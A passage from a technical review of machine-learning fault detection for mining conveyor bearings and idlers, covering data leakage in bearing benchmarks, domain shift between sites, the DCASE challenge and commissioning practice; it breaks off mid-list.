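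A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from recordings instead of equations. One network produces artificial signals, a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) adds a way for the user to choose how likely a generated signal is to be faulty. That could supply borderline cases, which are scarce in data sets where most bearings are either healthy or obviously damaged. But the method was developed on the Case Western Reserve and Paderborn bearings, and a generator trained on a few dozen bearings can't be expected to produce a kind of damage that none of them had.

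The simplest option is to copy existing faults with small changes. *Dual-Channel Acoustic Temporal–Spectral Representation and Noise-Perturbation Learning* (Wang and Li, 2026) used 2,495 recorded segments of idler sound in three states of health and added noise to the rare fault samples to make more of them. Overall accuracy was 95%, and the average F1 for the three states was 0.90. F1 was only 0.80 for severe faults, which matter most, so the other two states must have averaged about 0.95. Added noise can train a model to ignore background sound, but every copy still comes from the same few rollers.

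### Wrong with high confidence

Critics mainly worry that a transferred model can be wrong with no sign of uncertainty in its output. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a network trained to recognize only inner-ring and outer-ring faults gives them raw scores of 4 and 0, it reports an inner-ring fault with 98% probability. Because it has no "neither" class, it will also assign one of these faults to a recording of a healthy bearing or a jammed stone, possibly with high probability.

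Aligning the data doesn't remove this risk and can add to it, because it may place a new kind of fault among the old machine's healthy recordings. Extra training can also make a model worse, which is called negative transfer. In one of the fusion model's tests, the researchers withheld one load on the MFPT rig and then trained the model further on that rig's other loads. Accuracy at the withheld load fell from 54% to 39%, and accuracy at telling healthy from faulty fell from 59% to 47%. Staff at a mine without labelled faults would have seen the training error fall and concluded that the model was improving.

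Supporters reply that nobody should install a borrowed model without local adjustment. Pre-training is meant to cut the number of local faults an engineer needs from hundreds to a handful, and the results with five samples per fault type suggest that it often does. Engineers can also test the model on those same few faults, since a model that misclassifies them is not ready. Supporters add that most current models were trained on data from only five or ten laboratory rigs, and that accuracy on new machines has risen with each data set added.

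The reply is convincing for common faults on parts that a plant has in large numbers. A long conveyor may have dozens of failing rollers at any time, so an inspector with a microphone and a crew willing to cut open the old rollers could collect a useful set of examples in a few weeks. The reply is much weaker for belt rips and for faults in a drive pulley, of which a conveyor may have only one. The plant may have no examples of its own for these faults, and would then have to use the borrowed model without adjusting it.

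## Do published scores hold for parts the model has never met?

A plant with no fault data of its own can't test a model trained elsewhere, so it has to rely on published scores, which are very high. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing diagnosis. Seventeen reported scores of 97% or more, including five of exactly 100%, and the other reported over 94%. A mine is unlikely to get the same results.

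Vieira and colleagues argue that published scores can't be relied on to hold for new parts, because many of these models have learned to recognise individual bearings. Each bearing has small irregularities, as does its mounting, and both affect the vibration. If a network trains on a bearing labelled "outer-ring damage" and is tested on another recording of the same bearing, it can get the right answer by matching those irregularities, without having learned anything about outer-ring damage. This is data leakage, in which the test data share something with the training data that inflates the score. In a mine, the next roller to fail is usually one that nobody has recorded failing, so matching irregularities won't work.

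### How one bearing ends up in both training and test

Nine of the 18 papers used the Case Western Reserve data, where this is hard to avoid. The rig is an electric motor with a bearing at each end. Researchers burned a small pit into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of each test bearing, then recorded the bearing for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads. Vieira and colleagues left out the largest pits, leaving 18 faulty bearings, one for each combination of fault type, motor end and pit size (0.18, 0.36 or 0.53 mm). There is only one pair of healthy bearings.

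That shortage also makes accuracy a poor measure. In a test with 18 faulty setups and one healthy one, a model that always called the healthy motor faulty but got everything else right would score about 95%.

Leakage by segment happens when a researcher cuts each ten-second recording into one-second pieces and assigns them at random to training or test. The model may then train on seconds 2 and 4 of a recording and be tested on second 3. Overlapping pieces make this worse, because the test then contains near copies of the training data. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, show that careless splitting of overlapping windows can make a model with a true accuracy of roughly 20–60% appear 99.9% accurate. They avoid this by first cutting the recording into long blocks, then assigning whole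 blocks to training or test. But their bearing data come from a single run on one rig, so the same bearings still appear in both sets.

Leakage by repetition occurs when recordings of the same setup are in both the training and test data. The Paderborn data, for example, include 20 recordings of each bearing in each operating condition. If a model is trained on 15 of these and tested on the other five, no recording is used twice, but the bearing, its mounting and the operating condition are the same in both sets.

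Leakage is harder to spot when the data are split by operating condition, because the test looks fair. On the Case Western data, a researcher might train on the three lower loads and test on the highest, to see whether the model works at a new load. But every faulty bearing in the test set, with the same pit in the same place, was also in the training set.

Of the 18 papers, eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one didn't explain its method. None describes keeping the bearings used for training out of the test set. The sample is small and partly hand-picked, with ten papers drawn at random from one journal and eight taken from elsewhere. All 18 trained and tested within single data sets. Older counts broadly agree. Vieira and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2008 to 2020 in which 40 of the 41 papers using Case Western data had this kind of problem.

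The evidence for the Paderborn data is less one-sided than has been suggested. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues, 2024) has been cited as finding that only six of 55 papers split their data rigorously. According to its own summary, six papers dealt with data leakage properly and ten were likely to be affected by it, which leaves 39 in neither group.

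### Beating the best possible score

Vieira and colleagues use a small simulation to show how leakage can mislead. They invented 48 bearings, 24 healthy and 24 faulty, with 40 samples each. Every sample has two kinds of feature:

- Three fault features average 0 for a healthy bearing and 1.5 for a faulty one, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1.
- Forty-eight identity features each belong to one bearing. Their base value is 8, so they stand out far more clearly than the fault features, but they carry no information about faults in general.

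The best possible method for a new bearing is to average the three fault features and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75. Averaging three features cuts the noise to 1/√3, or 0.58. The threshold is therefore 0.75/0.58 = 1.3 standard deviations from either group's average, so this method classifies 90.3% of samples correctly.

Two simple models did beat it when the test contained new samples from the training bearings. Logistic regression can give each identity feature its own weight, so it can in effect store which bearings are faulty. The other model, a decision tree limited to three successive splits, can store only a few bearings and has to rely on the fault features. Logistic regression looked better on the leaky test, but the tree was better on new bearings whenever training included four or more bearings. Someone who used the leaky test to choose between them would then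 have picked the wrong model.

The researchers built the identity features into the simulation, so it shows only that this can happen. Finding out whether real networks do the same requires real recordings.

### One model, several test sets

Several teams had already found that scores fell when they changed how they split real data into training and test sets. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, report that Hendriks, Dumond and Knox got 95% accuracy on the Case Western data with a split by load and 53% with a split by pit size, which puts different faulty bearings in the training and test sets. Wheat and colleagues tried six diagnosis methods on two data sets and saw accuracy drop by more than 40% depending on the split.

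Defenders of the high scores could reasonably answer that holding bearings out of training leaves fewer to learn from, so the model may simply be worse. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues trained a network, froze it, and changed only the test set. On the Paderborn data, for example, they trained on three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 repetitions and the first 75% of each recording, then tested the same network on the data they had held back. They repeated this for 20 different choices of training bearings.

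The network gives a separate yes or no for each type of fault, and the score is the average AUROC across the types. The table shows results for networks that used the raw vibration signal.

| Test set | Paderborn | Case Western | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Training bearings, new operating condition | 0.87 | 1.00 | |
| Some training bearings, with worse damage | | | 0.90 |
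| Training bearings, repeated recordings | 0.99 | | |
| Unused last part of the training recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The critics' best evidence comes from the Paderborn data, where a network was almost perfect on further recordings of bearings it had trained on but hardly better than guessing on new bearings. Because both results came from the same network, a shortage of training bearings can't explain the gap.

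The Case Western figures are more extreme and harder to interpret. Each network trained on only three recordings, one bearing for each fault type, all with the same pit size and load. It scored 1.00 on the same bearings at the other loads but 0.63 on new ones. The new bearings also had a different pit size, so unfamiliar damage might explain part of the drop. But Rosa and colleagues found no link between pit size and how confidently their model detected a fault, and they cite an earlier analysis in which taking the rig apart and reassembling it seemed to matter more than pit size. Differences in the bearings and their mounting are therefore the more likely explanation. The tests also left out healthy bearings, so they measure how well a model tells fault types apart, not how well it detects a fault.

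In the University of Ottawa data, by contrast, reusing training bearings in the test set raised the score by only 0.03. The data cover 20 bearings, five for each of four fault types (inner ring, outer ring, ball and cage). The researchers recorded each bearing when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, always at 1,750 revolutions a minute. The increase was probably small because only part of the test set came from training bearings, and because each bearing appears in training both healthy and damaged, so recognising a bearing doesn't reveal whether it is faulty. Testing on later parts of the training recordings still brought the score to almost exactly 1.

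Leakage also hid the advantage of using the envelope spectrum. On new Paderborn bearings, the envelope spectrum scored 0.77, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary frequency spectrum and 0.54 for the raw signal. With repeated recordings, all three scored 0.99 or 1.00.

Vieira and colleagues also identified the internal features that most influenced one Case Western network's classifications and compared their values across recordings. The values were nearly the same for all recordings of one bearing, whatever the load, but inconsistent across bearings with the same ring fault. On new bearings, this network scored 0.95 for inner-ring faults, 0.79 for ball faults and 0.54 for outer-ring faults.

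*Learning the Language of Vibration*, by Mannone, Fischer and Dazer, describes a 2021 experiment that hints at what such features might be. Liefstingh and colleagues removed the time information from spectrograms and found that classification hardly suffered. The rate of the knocks only shows up over time, so the networks can't have depended on it much. They may have learned how each test setup rings, which is of no use on a different machine.

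### More bearings, or more recordings?

If the problem is too few bearings, recording the same ones for longer shouldn't help much. Rosa and colleagues tested this on the Case Western data by training on two thirds of the faulty bearings and testing on the rest, which gave an AUROC of 0.91. When they used only the first half of each recording, the AUROC was 0.90. When they trained on one third of the bearings, which also halves the data, it fell to 0.80.

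Vieira and colleagues found the same trend on the Ottawa data. They trained on one to four of the five bearings for each fault type and adjusted the number of training rounds so that the network always processed about 21,600 samples in total. The score rose with the number of bearings, as it did on the Paderborn, Case Western and Hanoi data.

So a mine with one month of recordings from 500 rollers is probably in a better position than a laboratory with a year of recordings from five, if someone knows which of the 500 were faulty. None of these data sets has more than a handful of bearings per fault type, so they don't show where the improvement from adding more parts levels off.

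Not all the scores on new bearings were poor. On the Ottawa data, the tuned network scored 0.93. At a detection rate of 90%, it wrongly reported an inner-ring fault in 6.5% of the recordings without one, an outer-ring fault in 7.6% and a ball fault in 9.1%. The false-alarm rate for cage faults was 46%. On the Paderborn data, it was 24% for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults. The first three rates are low enough that the network's reports could help in planning maintenance, but reports with a 60% false-alarm rate would help very little.

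### A random forest against a deep network

Without leakage, deep networks lose much of their apparent lead. Vieira and colleagues compared their network with a random forest that used overall vibration measures and the height of the envelope spectrum at the calculated fault frequencies. The scores below are averages over 100 splits in which no bearing appears in both the training and test data.

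| Data set | Random forest | Deep network, best input |
|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 0.851 | 0.745 |
| Hanoi | 0.805 | 0.769 |
| Paderborn | 0.698 | 0.796 |
| Ottawa | 0.856 | 0.931 |

The forest won on two of the four, even though the comparison slightly favours the network by using the best of its three kinds of input. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests partly explain why deep networks became so popular, because larger models can memorise bearings more easily. On the Paderborn data, the network needed the envelope spectrum to win and scored only 0.55 with the raw signal, which further supports engineers who want to build physics into the model.

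Simple models are not necessarily better for this job. Rosa and colleagues scored 0.91 on the Case Western data with a deep network pre-trained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on spectrograms. That is higher than the forest's 0.85, but the two tests were different. Rosa and colleagues kept every faulty test bearing out of training. However, they used recordings from the healthy bearing at the other end of the motor in each faulty setup as examples of "no fault here". There are only two healthy bearings, so the same ones appeared in both training and test.

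Vieira and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, closed this gap by training on the healthy bearing from one end and testing on the healthy bearing from the other. These numbers don't show how much of the 0.91 would remain after that change.

### What the other side says

Some tests on parts not used in training did produce excellent scores. Lessmeier and colleagues, who made the Paderborn data, used different bearings for training and testing and reported 98.3% accuracy. Vieira and colleagues name two later studies that apparently did the same and also got strong results. Vieira's team tried to reproduce these scores from the published instructions and couldn't.

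The failed reproduction could reflect a mistake in either study. Vieira and colleagues also added one healthy and one inner-ring bearing to the original selection and measured AUROC instead of accuracy. But the original accuracy was 98.3%, while their best network reached an AUROC of only 0.69 on outer-ring faults. The two extra bearings seem unlikely to explain all of that difference.

Domain adaptation studies train and test on different operating conditions to see whether a model survives a change of speed or load, and they keep the bearing fixed to isolate that effect. The experiment is sound, but its score can mislead a reader who takes it as a forecast for a plant. A crew that knows a bearing is faulty replaces it, so a model will seldom need to diagnose a bearing whose fault was already in its training data.

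Healthy bearings are different, because they stay in the machine for years. A detector trained on the sound of one conveyor will keep monitoring the same healthy rollers, so for that use they can reasonably appear in both the training and test data. The detector still needs testing on healthy rollers that weren't in its training data, because every replacement introduces one.

Some recent papers only partly address this criticism. In *FreqCondNorm*, Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026) cite the rule of keeping bearings apart and call their split leakage-free, but they describe splitting by recording. They report 99.2% accuracy on the Case Western data, where each faulty bearing has about four recordings, one per load. If 70% of the recordings went into training at random, a test recording would have about a 97% chance of sharing its bearing with at least one training recording. When they kept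 the whole Case Western set out of pre-training and didn't train on its labels, accuracy was 24.7%. Part of that drop must come from the move to an unfamiliar rig, but it does show that the 99.2% is a poor guide to accuracy on a new machine.

Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, also use "leakage-safe" to mean that no recording is in both the training and test sets. Three of their six tests (a new load, a new sampling rate and a new operating condition) appear to use the same faulty bearings as training. The other three use different ones. Because the label covers both kinds of test, readers have to check what the researchers held out.

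Mannone and colleagues did hold out bearings. They pre-trained a network on about 400 hours of vibration data from 16 public data sets, leaving out the Paderborn data, then adapted the network to some Paderborn bearings and tested it on others. It did substantially better than a network trained from scratch. Pre-training can therefore help with bearings that weren't in a model's training data, though one benchmark with a few dozen bearings can't show how far this benefit extends.

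### How a plant should split its data

Whatever will be new to the detector in use should be held out of training. Vieira and colleagues recommend holding out bearings first and moving to stricter splits where possible. The same reasoning extends to whole sites.

| Held out | The score then applies to | What can still inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings | A replacement bearing in a familiar machine | Vibration from neighbouring bearings |
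| Groups of neighbouring sensors | Another part of a familiar conveyor | The same frame, belt and load |
| Machines | Another machine at the same plant | The same sensors, noise and analysts |
| Sites | A new plant | Shared suppliers and labelling habits |

Few plants record which individual bearing sits where, especially for idlers. Where such records are missing, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting training and test data by sensor position or, better, by groups of neighbouring sensors, as Bauler and colleagues did with their pulley bearings. Unless each group covered an entire conveyor, Bauler and colleagues' AUROC of 0.94 applies to unseen parts of conveyors that also supplied training data, not to new conveyors.

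Even when the training and test sets share no bearings, information about the test bearings can still leak into the detector's development. To prevent this, engineers should calculate any scaling of the data, choose the features and set the alarm threshold without using the test bearings. They should also split the data before making altered copies of rare faults. If the detector keeps learning after installation, its updates must exclude data from the bearings reserved for checking it.

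No train-test split protects against flaws in data collection. If a crew recorded all the bad rollers on a wet day and all the good ones on a dry day, a model could score well on new rollers by detecting wet conditions.

A single split is also unreliable when there are few bearings. Across the 100 Paderborn splits, the network's score had an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so one lucky choice of test bearings could have given 0.93. Publishing the average, the spread and the list of bearings in each split would prevent most of the confusion.

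### What would settle it

The quickest useful step would be for the researchers who reported strong scores on held-out Paderborn bearings to publish their code, or for someone independent of both sides to run their methods. Vieira and colleagues have published their code. If the 98.3% score were reproduced, at least one kind of model could learn bearing faults from a few examples, and the critics' poor results would be due to the models they chose.

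A mine would still need to run the frozen-model experiment on a working conveyor to answer the question. The operator could record several hundred rollers, cut them open after removal, and train one model on some of them. It would then test the model on later recordings of the training rollers and on rollers left out of training. The gap between the two scores would measure how much the model depends on recognising individual rollers. Repeating this with 50, 100 and 200 training rollers would show whether the gap closes. In the simulation it shrank as the number of training bearings grew. If real rollers behave the same way, a large mine could eventually get a trustworthy score from its own data, but a plant with four drive pulleys would never have enough bearings to run the experiment.

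## Does a detector survive a move to another site?

Testing a detector on bearings left out of training shows whether it works on an unfamiliar part, but moving it to another plant changes far more than the part. The new conveyor may run faster, carry wetter ore or stand beside a crusher. Its rollers may come from another supplier, and its crew may replace them earlier, so faults there look milder. *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), a review of research around the DCASE machine-sound challenge, warns that changing the type or position of the microphone can alter the signal much more than a subtle fault does.

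The table sorts the moves by size.

| Move | What changes | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| New speed or load | How often and how hard the balls strike a pit | Often, mostly on laboratory rigs |
| New sensor or mounting | How much of the fault reaches the sensor, and how much noise comes with it | Rarely on conveyors |
| New machine of the same type | The frame and housing, which ring differently | Mostly by withholding a laboratory rig from training |
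| New site | All of the above, plus ore, noise, suppliers and maintenance habits | Hardly at all |

### What a shift does to the threshold

A detector can fail after a move even if it still distinguishes healthy parts from faulty ones as well as before, because its threshold was set for the old site. Suppose the anomaly scores of healthy and faulty idlers are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%.

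Suppose the new site shifts every score by the same amount. A thicker sensor bracket that passes less vibration might lower them all by 1, and a noisy machine nearby might raise them all by 1. The table shows one check of 10,000 idlers, 100 of them faulty, with the threshold left at 2.33.

| Site | Faults found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 75 | 99 | 43% |
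| New site, scores 1 lower | 37 | 4 | 90% |
| New site, scores 1 higher | 95 | 909 | 9% |

A crew that received 909 false alarms would complain on the first day. If the detector instead raised 41 alarms, 37 of them genuine, the crew would probably conclude that it works better than the supplier promised, and would have no reason to inspect the 63 faulty idlers it missed.

AUROC is 0.98 in all three rows because shifting every score equally doesn't change their order. Reporting only AUROC at a new site would therefore hide either failure. An engineer can easily correct the threshold by recording healthy idlers at the new site and setting it 2.33 above their average score.

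That repair doesn't work if the move brings healthy and faulty scores closer together. Suppose the new bracket damps the knocks of a bad bearing but not the ordinary rumble, so that healthy scores still average 0 but faulty scores average only 1.5. The detection rate drops to 20%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Healthy recordings from the new site look normal, so only a recording of a faulty idler there can reveal the problem.

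### A new speed or load

Speed and load don't matter equally. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared them on a laboratory gearbox in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*. They trained a network on a healthy gearbox and three kinds of fault under each of two steady conditions. Then they tested it on a run in which the rig switched from one condition to the other and back, and a fault appeared during the run.

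The network identified a broken tooth with an average accuracy of 80% when the rig switched between 2,000 and 1,500 revolutions a minute. Accuracy was 100% when the torque switched between 20 and 15 newton-metres at a constant speed. Changing the speed shifts the frequencies in the vibration signal, whereas changing the load mostly affects the signal's strength.

Han and colleagues then kept the part of the network that extracts features and trained a new, simple classifier on its output. Accuracy on the broken tooth rose to 95%. They suspect that the original classifier had fit the training conditions too closely.

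This is about as small as a move can be, since the gearbox and sensors stayed the same and the training data apparently included both speeds. Only the transitions between them were new. A model that loses 20 points there can't be expected to cope with a conveyor running at a speed missing from its training data. On the chain conveyor described earlier, some detectors scored healthy clips at an unfamiliar speed as more abnormal than faulty ones.

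The perfect score for load should also be treated with some caution, because a drop from 20 to 15 newton-metres is small compared with the change in load when a full conveyor belt empties.

### From a handheld recorder to a drone

The best test of a new sensor on conveyors comes from *Intelligent Fault Detection for Belt Conveyor Idlers Using Machine Learning*, the thesis that produced the CASSAD detector. Its last study trained networks on handheld recordings of idlers and then adapted them to drone recordings. The drone added rotor noise, and its distance from the idlers kept changing.

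The models classified half-second sound clips as normal or as one of three fault stages. On handheld recordings, the best single design averaged 96.9%, and an ensemble of such models reached 98.0%. The drone results depended on how the sound was presented to the network and how the network was adapted.

| Recordings | Input | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld | Best ensemble | No adaptation needed | 98.0% |
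| Drone | Mel-spectrogram | Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7% |
| Drone | Mel-spectrogram | Fine-tuning with alignment | 86.0% |
| Drone | MFCC | Fine-tuning with L2-SP | 90.5% |

A mel-spectrogram is a spectrogram with its pitch bands spaced roughly as the ear hears them. MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) boil this down to a few numbers describing the overall shape of the spectrum. The alignment method pushes the handheld and drone features towards the same averages and correlations, a relative of the alignment methods described earlier. L2-SP is a brake on fine-tuning, which adds a penalty for every step the weights take away from their pre-trained values:

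total error = classification error + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ are the weights learned from handheld recordings, θ the current ones, and λ sets how strong the brake is.

Even the best drone result has an error rate of 9.5%, nearly five times the 2.0% of the handheld ensemble. That result also relied on fine-tuning with labelled recordings from the drone, so a plant would not get it by using the old model on a drone unchanged. Alignment gained 1.3 points with mel-spectrograms but generally made MFCC models worse, and no method was best throughout. A mine without labelled drone recordings could not have known which of the tested options to choose.

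The real fall may be smaller, because 98.0% is too high a starting point if half-second pieces of one recording leaked between the training and test data. Still, the study changed how the microphone was carried, which a mine might well do too. Achouch and colleagues point out that both sets of recordings come from the same installation, so the study didn't test the detector with another site's idlers, belt or background noise.

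### Machines that nobody could tune for

The DCASE challenge has tested changed conditions more systematically, though on smaller machines. Under the rules in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026), teams get 990 healthy clips of each machine recorded under one set of conditions, the source domain, and only ten recorded under another, the target domain. The domains may differ in speed, load, microphone position or background noise. The test contains 100 healthy and 100 faulty clips in total across the two domains. A system has to judge them all with a single threshold, without knowing which domain a clip comes from.

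The organisers ran a simple autoencoder on seven machines. Each AUROC in the table measures how well it separates the faulty clips of both domains from the healthy clips of the domain named in the column.

| Machine | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Toy car, simulated recording | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gearbox | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Valve | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Slide rail | 0.67 | 0.45 |
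| Bearing | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Fan | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The average falls from 0.67 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. For the toy car, the slide rail and the fan, healthy clips from the target domain looked more abnormal than the faulty clips, so keeping the old threshold would cause many false alarms. But scores for the valve and the bearing hardly changed, so a plant can't predict from the kind of move alone whether its detector will get worse.

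A second version of the autoencoder compares each error with the usual errors in each domain and keeps the smaller result. It raised the toy car's target score from 0.38 to 0.53 and the average from 0.53 to 0.55. The challenge's final test used five new types of machine for which teams had no faulty examples: a toy drone, an electric toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a blower. On these, the second version scored 54.8, lower than the simple version's 59.8.

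These final scores from DCASE combine the source AUROC, the target AUROC and a partial AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%. Random guessing scores about 50. The winning entry scored 70.2, and 24 of the 52 teams scored lower than the organisers' simple autoencoder. Teams could train on healthy clips of each new machine, so the scores measure how well a method carries over to new machines. Detecting faults with an already trained model and no local recordings would have been harder.

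DCASE also published the systems' yes-or-no verdicts, which didn't count towards the ranking. A system could therefore rank well with a poorly chosen threshold. The entry in 20th place, with a score of 62.4, found between 10% and 17% of the faults on each machine. The entry in 29th, with 61.9, raised an alarm on every clip. Some teams probably put little effort into the threshold because it didn't affect their rank. But even the winner found only about half the faults on the toy drone, the sewing machine and the sander. On the blower it found all of them, but also flagged roughly two thirds of the healthy clips.

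The organisers recorded these machines in a laboratory, played factory noise through loudspeakers and simulated some of the recordings. An electric toothbrush is also very different from a conveyor idler. But the challenge closely reproduces the data available at a new site, where engineers have healthy recordings, no faults and nothing to tune on.

The last two DCASE rounds have focused on noise. In the 2025 final, where the machines included a coffee grinder and a home camera, teams also got recordings of either the machine without noise or the noise without the machine. Nishida and colleagues note that a plant can make these recordings only if it can stop the noise or the machine. In 2026 the organisers supplied a second microphone further from the machine, which picks up relatively more of the background.

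### How many studies reached a second site

For conveyors themselves, Achouch and colleagues counted where the researchers in their 131 studies did their testing.

| Where researchers tested | Studies |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 61 |
| One working site | 59 |
| Several sites | 7 |
| Laboratory and field | 4 |

Not all of the seven show whether a detector survives a move. Video from several coal mines makes the data more varied, but it tests a move only if the researchers keep one mine out of training. Achouch and colleagues found that 11 of the 131 studies fully tested their model on an independent site, data set or operating condition. For 94, they found no such test or couldn't tell. None of the 131 adapted a model from one site to another, and the nearest attempt was the switch from handheld to drone recordings.

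The review left out conference papers and work in languages other than English, which may matter because Chinese mining journals publish on conveyors. It also omits 39 of the 214 reports sought, which could not be obtained. Even if there were twice as many multi-site studies as the review found, roughly nine in ten studies would still cover only one site.

There is some indirect evidence that scores drop outside the original setting. Two studies of cameras that detect belt damage reported a mean average precision (a combined measure of finding and correctly labelling objects) of about 97% on limited data. Others scored 92.4% on a public benchmark and 73.8% on four kinds of hazard in the field. The tasks differed as well as the data, so the differences between these scores can't be attributed to the setting alone. Variation within a single plant is easier to interpret. The optical-fibre study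 at a coal-fired power station reported an accuracy of 90.3%, with a spread of 4.9 points between splits of its data.

Achouch and colleagues conclude that results from one site may not carry over to another without recalibration, adaptation or more local data. Their conclusion is fair but rests mostly on a lack of tests, and nobody has shown that a conveyor detector fails at a second mine either.

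### Letting the detector adjust itself

Collecting data at a new site takes time, and conditions keep changing afterwards. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the detector to incoming recordings while it runs. Many networks rescale their internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Adaptive batch normalization, a common form of test-time adaptation, recalculates both from each new batch of recordings, which brings the values from a louder site back into the range the network was trained on.

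If every recording in a batch from a failing machine contains the fault, the fault becomes part of the batch average, and subtracting that average also removes the fault.

Slow faults are the worst case, as with the rolling store of normal recordings that Nam and colleagues proposed, and a simple model shows how much can go unnoticed. Suppose a bearing's score rises by g a week, and each week the detector moves its idea of normal towards the latest score by a fraction a of the gap between them. The gap then settles at

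gap = g / a

If a fault raises the score by 0.2 a week (g = 0.2) and the baseline moves 20% of the way toward the score each week (a = 0.2), the gap between them never exceeds 1. A detector with a fixed baseline and a threshold of 2.33 would raise an alarm in week 12. With the same threshold, the adapting detector would still not have raised one in week 25, when the score has risen by 5. The fault would have to raise the score by more than 0.47 a week to trigger it.

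Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, try to prevent this by restricting what the detector may adapt to. Their method, TARD, separates control variables, which operators set, from sensor measurements, which respond to the state of the machine. It works as follows:

1. An autoencoder learns from plentiful healthy data, and the engineers then freeze it.
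2. At the new machine or operating condition, a small extra network learns from a limited number of healthy samples to correct the autoencoder's predictions. It receives only the control variables.
3. During operation, the extra network keeps adjusting to new control settings. A fault that shows up only in the sensor measurements can't influence the correction.
4. The system raises an alarm when the remaining error exceeds a threshold based on the local healthy samples.

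TARD was tested on two rigs that pump mixtures such as air and water through pipes. Operators set the flow rates, and researchers introduced faults by hand. The table shows the F1 scores on one rig, with 500 local healthy samples.

| Fault | No adaptation | Adaptive batch normalization | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leak | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Air blockage | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

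Naive adaptation did worse than no adaptation on the air leak, as expected from the warning about absorbed faults. It helped a lot on the diverted flow, because the unadapted model was almost useless there. TARD outperformed both in all three rows, and its AUROC for the air leak was 0.92, up from 0.78.

The other rig gives much weaker support. For a blocked air line, TARD raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.70, but AUROC stayed at 0.61. Its scores separated faulty from healthy running no better than before, so the gain must come largely from raising more alarms. The fault was present for about two thirds of those recordings, so a permanent alarm would have had an F1 of at least 0.80. It would also have beaten TARD on two more of the six faults.

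Both rigs were also single installations, so the "new" setting was the same equipment under other conditions. The idea would apply fairly naturally to a conveyor, since many plants already log belt speed and tonnage, which are control variables. These can account for more frequent knocks but not for the effect of a new crusher nearby, so TARD would leave that kind of shift uncorrected.

Sun and Fink mention that owners may refuse to share recordings for privacy or commercial reasons. TARD adapts a trained network without the original machine's data, so a supplier could use a network trained for one customer to help another without handing over anyone's recordings. The tests on two flow rigs don't show how well this would work between mines.

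### Commissioning at a new plant

A plant that buys a detector trained elsewhere can guard against most of these failures when it installs the system. The procedure below is deduced from these failures, and nobody appears to have measured how much lost performance it would recover on a conveyor.

1. Record a local baseline. An inspector should walk the line first, so that the crew can replace the rollers already known to be bad. The recordings should cover every belt speed, full and empty belts, and wet and dry days. A planned stop is a chance to record the neighbouring machines alone.
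2. Run silently beside the existing inspection. The detector's alarms go into a log, and the crew carries on as before. Afterwards engineers compare the log with what the inspectors found and with the condition of the rollers that came out.
3. Reset the thresholds from local healthy scores, for each stretch of conveyor if the background varies along it.
4. Test with known worn parts. The crew fits worn rollers at marked positions, including the loudest places and those furthest from a sensor.
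5. Repeat the relevant steps after a new sensor, a moved bracket, a replaced belt, a change of speed or a software update.

The third step takes more data than one might expect. If an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among ten healthy recordings, about 9% of later healthy recordings will exceed it on average. The ten target clips in DCASE are therefore too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. With 500 independent recordings, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, though the true rate could easily be between 0.3% and 2%. Recordings of one roller on one afternoon are far from independent, so 500 of them may give little more information than one.

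During the silent run, the rollers that the detector rated healthy deserve as much attention as those it flagged. A mine that replaces 40 rollers a day removes about 1,100 in four weeks. If the crew cuts them open, any worn roller that never triggered an alarm is a missed fault, which an alarm log cannot show. This check does not find bad rollers that both the inspectors and the detector overlooked, because those stay in the conveyor.

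The fourth step uses worn rollers to check for squeezed scores, which a healthy baseline can't reveal. The crew should also take out and refit a few healthy rollers, because handling alone may change how a roller sounds, as it may have done on Nam and colleagues' test conveyor. If the refitted healthy rollers raise alarms too, the test hasn't shown that the detector can detect wear.

Plants are most likely to skip repeating the check. A technician who moves a microphone by a metre to reach a bolt has made one of the moves in the first table, probably without telling anyone. Leaving one worn roller in a safe, accessible test position would make the recheck easy. If that roller's score drops after maintenance, the sensor has changed.

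### A trial across sites

Settling the question would take several mines, perhaps six, with the same type of sensor on a few hundred rollers each, and crews willing to cut open every roller they remove. Engineers would train a detector on five of the mines and test it at the sixth, then repeat this until each mine had been the one left out. At every left-out mine they would measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at four stages:

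- with the model and threshold exactly as shipped
- with the threshold reset from local healthy recordings
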